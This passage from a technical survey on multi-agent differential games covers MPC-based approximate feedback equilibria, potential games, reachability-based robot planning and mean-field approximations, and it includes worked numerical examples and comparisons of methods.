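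*Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by changing the game that the agents solve at each step. The method adjusts the length of the plan and the penalties on its final state until the resulting rule comes as close as possible to satisfying the Riccati equations of the feedback game. The hazard game shows why this can work. If the agents give the final hazard a weight of 0.4 instead of 1 when they make their first plan, each removes 2/13 at the first step. Replanning with the true weight then gives 3/13 at the second step, and both actions are exactly those of the feedback equilibrium.

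In a game with two agents and two state variables, the method's path stayed within 0.01 of the feedback equilibrium path, compared with 0.14 for an earlier method that adjusts only the length of the plan. With four state variables, the figures were 0.027 and 0.051. Varga and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this error, but for the larger game it was 0.371, about 14 times the actual error.

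The limit applies only without constraints, and calculating it requires the exact feedback equilibrium, so wherever it applies we could use the exact solution instead. The method is more useful when there are constraints, and in one constrained example it kept the state within the allowed range. But Varga and colleagues did not measure how close the resulting path was to a constrained feedback equilibrium. Tuning the penalties may also find only a local optimum, and the user has to check afterwards that the resulting rule is stable.

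| Method | Solution it looks for | Test | What a solution guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Feedback | 3 agents, 14 state variables, under 0.25 s | Equilibrium of the approximate game |
| *Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games* | Feedback, worst-moment costs | 3 agents, 15 state variables, under 1 s | At best an approximate local equilibrium |
| Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Open-loop, with constraints | 3 agents, 0.09 s | Zero slopes for every agent |
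| Varga and colleagues | Approximate feedback, with constraints | 2 agents, 4 state variables | Limit on path error, without constraints only |

The times come from different problems and computers, so they show only that small games can be solved fast enough for real-time use. Replanning also weakens any safety guarantee. *Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games* points out that agents follow only the start of each solution, so a collision-free plan does not guarantee that they will avoid collisions.

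### Potential games

Some games with many agents reduce to a single optimisation. A game is a potential game if there is one function Φ such that, whenever a single agent changes its strategy from uᵢ to uᵢ′,

Jᵢ(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ) = Φ(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ) − Φ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ).

Any strategies that minimise Φ are then a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could lower its own cost could also lower Φ.

The one-step hazard game meets this condition because, as we saw with two agents, adding the others' squared efforts to each agent's cost gives everyone the same cost. With n agents, this shared cost is Φ = x² + u₁² + … + uₙ². Minimising it gives uᵢ = −1/(n + 1), or −1/4 for three agents. The three agents in the earlier example cycled because they jumped between 0 and −1/2 together, and Φ is 1 at both points. If they take turns instead, every move lowers Φ. The first agent removes 1/2, the second 1/4 and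 the third 1/8, which reduces Φ to 0.34. Further rounds bring it towards its minimum of 0.25.

Minimising Φ does not minimise the agents' total cost. With ten agents, the equilibrium leaves 1/11 of the hazard, while the joint optimum leaves 1/101. A potential also does not guarantee that an equilibrium can be found quickly. Garrido-Merchán notes that in congestion games, where agents choose between routes that slow down with use, agents who keep switching to better routes always reach an equilibrium but may need exponentially many moves.

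In the two-step hazard game, Φ is the final hazard squared plus all four efforts squared. Minimising Φ gives the open-loop equilibrium, in which the agents follow fixed plans and so cannot influence one another's efforts, and 1/5 of the hazard is left. It does not give the feedback equilibrium, which leaves 3/13.

For robots that share a space, a potential exists under open-loop play if each robot's movement depends only on its own actions and the two robots in each pair assign the same cost to being close together. Φ is then the sum of the robots' individual costs plus each pair's shared cost, counted once. A lorry and a cyclist who put different weights on a near miss would not meet the second condition.

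*Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) builds a planner on this idea. For each robot, the planner calculates a region around the planned path that contains every position bounded disturbances could push the robot to. It adds a penalty to the robots' costs to keep these regions apart. Each robot then repeatedly improves its plan in response to its neighbours' plans. If robots change their plans only when doing so lowers their own cost by at least ε, each change also lowers Φ by at least ε, so the process must stop after finitely many changes. At that point, no robot can gain more than ε by changing its plan alone.

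Mai and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on real robots, in two and three dimensions. But the planner penalises overlap between the robots' regions rather than forbidding it, so a robot could still accept some overlap to save time or effort. The regions also account for disturbances to a robot that follows its plan, but not for a robot that abandons it.

*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which the agents' concern for one another is not quite symmetric. It uses a function Φ for which the two sides of the condition above may differ by up to α. A minimum of Φ is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than α by changing only its own strategy. In these games, α is proportional to the largest total asymmetry between one agent and all the others.

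They also prove that policy gradients converge in these games. With symmetric interactions, the agents reach an equilibrium even if each adjusts its strategy independently, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. With asymmetric interactions, a version of the method that keeps the strategies within set limits converges to an approximate equilibrium. The limitation is that each agent's strategy uses only its own state, so an agent can plan for where the others will probably be but cannot react if one turns up elsewhere.

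### Replacing the crowd by its average

With thousands of agents, even one optimisation over everybody's plans may be too large. A mean-field game avoids it by assuming that the agents are interchangeable and that each is affected only by how the whole population is distributed, not by who is where. The solution method alternates between two steps:

1. Take the population's distribution over time as given, and solve one agent's control problem.
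2. Simulate a population in which everyone uses that solution, and calculate the new distribution.

If the distribution no longer changes, the strategy is a mean-field equilibrium. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of agents, because the method solves for only one strategy. Like other best-response methods, it can cycle, but Garrido-Merchán explains that it converges with suitable damping if agents prefer to avoid crowds.

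As an example of the mean-field approximation, suppose that n agents share a hazard of 1, which falls by the average of their efforts instead of the sum. Each agent's cost is the square of the remaining hazard plus the square of its own effort. In the exact equilibrium, each agent makes an effort of 1/(n + 1). In the mean-field game, no agent can affect the average, so none makes any effort. If all agents did the same in the real game, each would have a cost of 1, and a single agent could lower its cost by at most 1/(n² + 1) by making some effort. This is 0.2 with two agents and about 0.0001 with a hundred.

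The mean-field solution is therefore accurate for a large population, but each agent has a cost of 1, when each could have a cost of 1/2 if all agreed to an effort of 1/2. A planner who controls the whole population would solve a different problem, called mean-field control.

When agents start or move at random, the approximation is usually less accurate. If costs and dynamics change smoothly with the distribution, the most an agent can gain by departing from the mean-field strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. Garrido-Merchán calculates this factor as 0.316 for ten agents, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand, which must then be multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. The guarantee is almost useless for the handful of vehicles at an intersection. It also fails if one agent's influence on another stays large as the number of agents grows,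 which Plank and Zhang consider common in realistic networks.

A collision is an influence of this kind. Moving one robot among 10,000 changes the population's distribution by only one part in 10,000, but if it moves into another robot's path, it harms the other robot as much as it would if there were only two of them. If the 10,000 robots are placed independently and uniformly at random over a square kilometre, the average density is only one robot per 100 square metres, but about 157 pairs would be within a metre of each other. A mean-field model can help keep the density low, but each robot still needs a way to avoid the particular robots near it.
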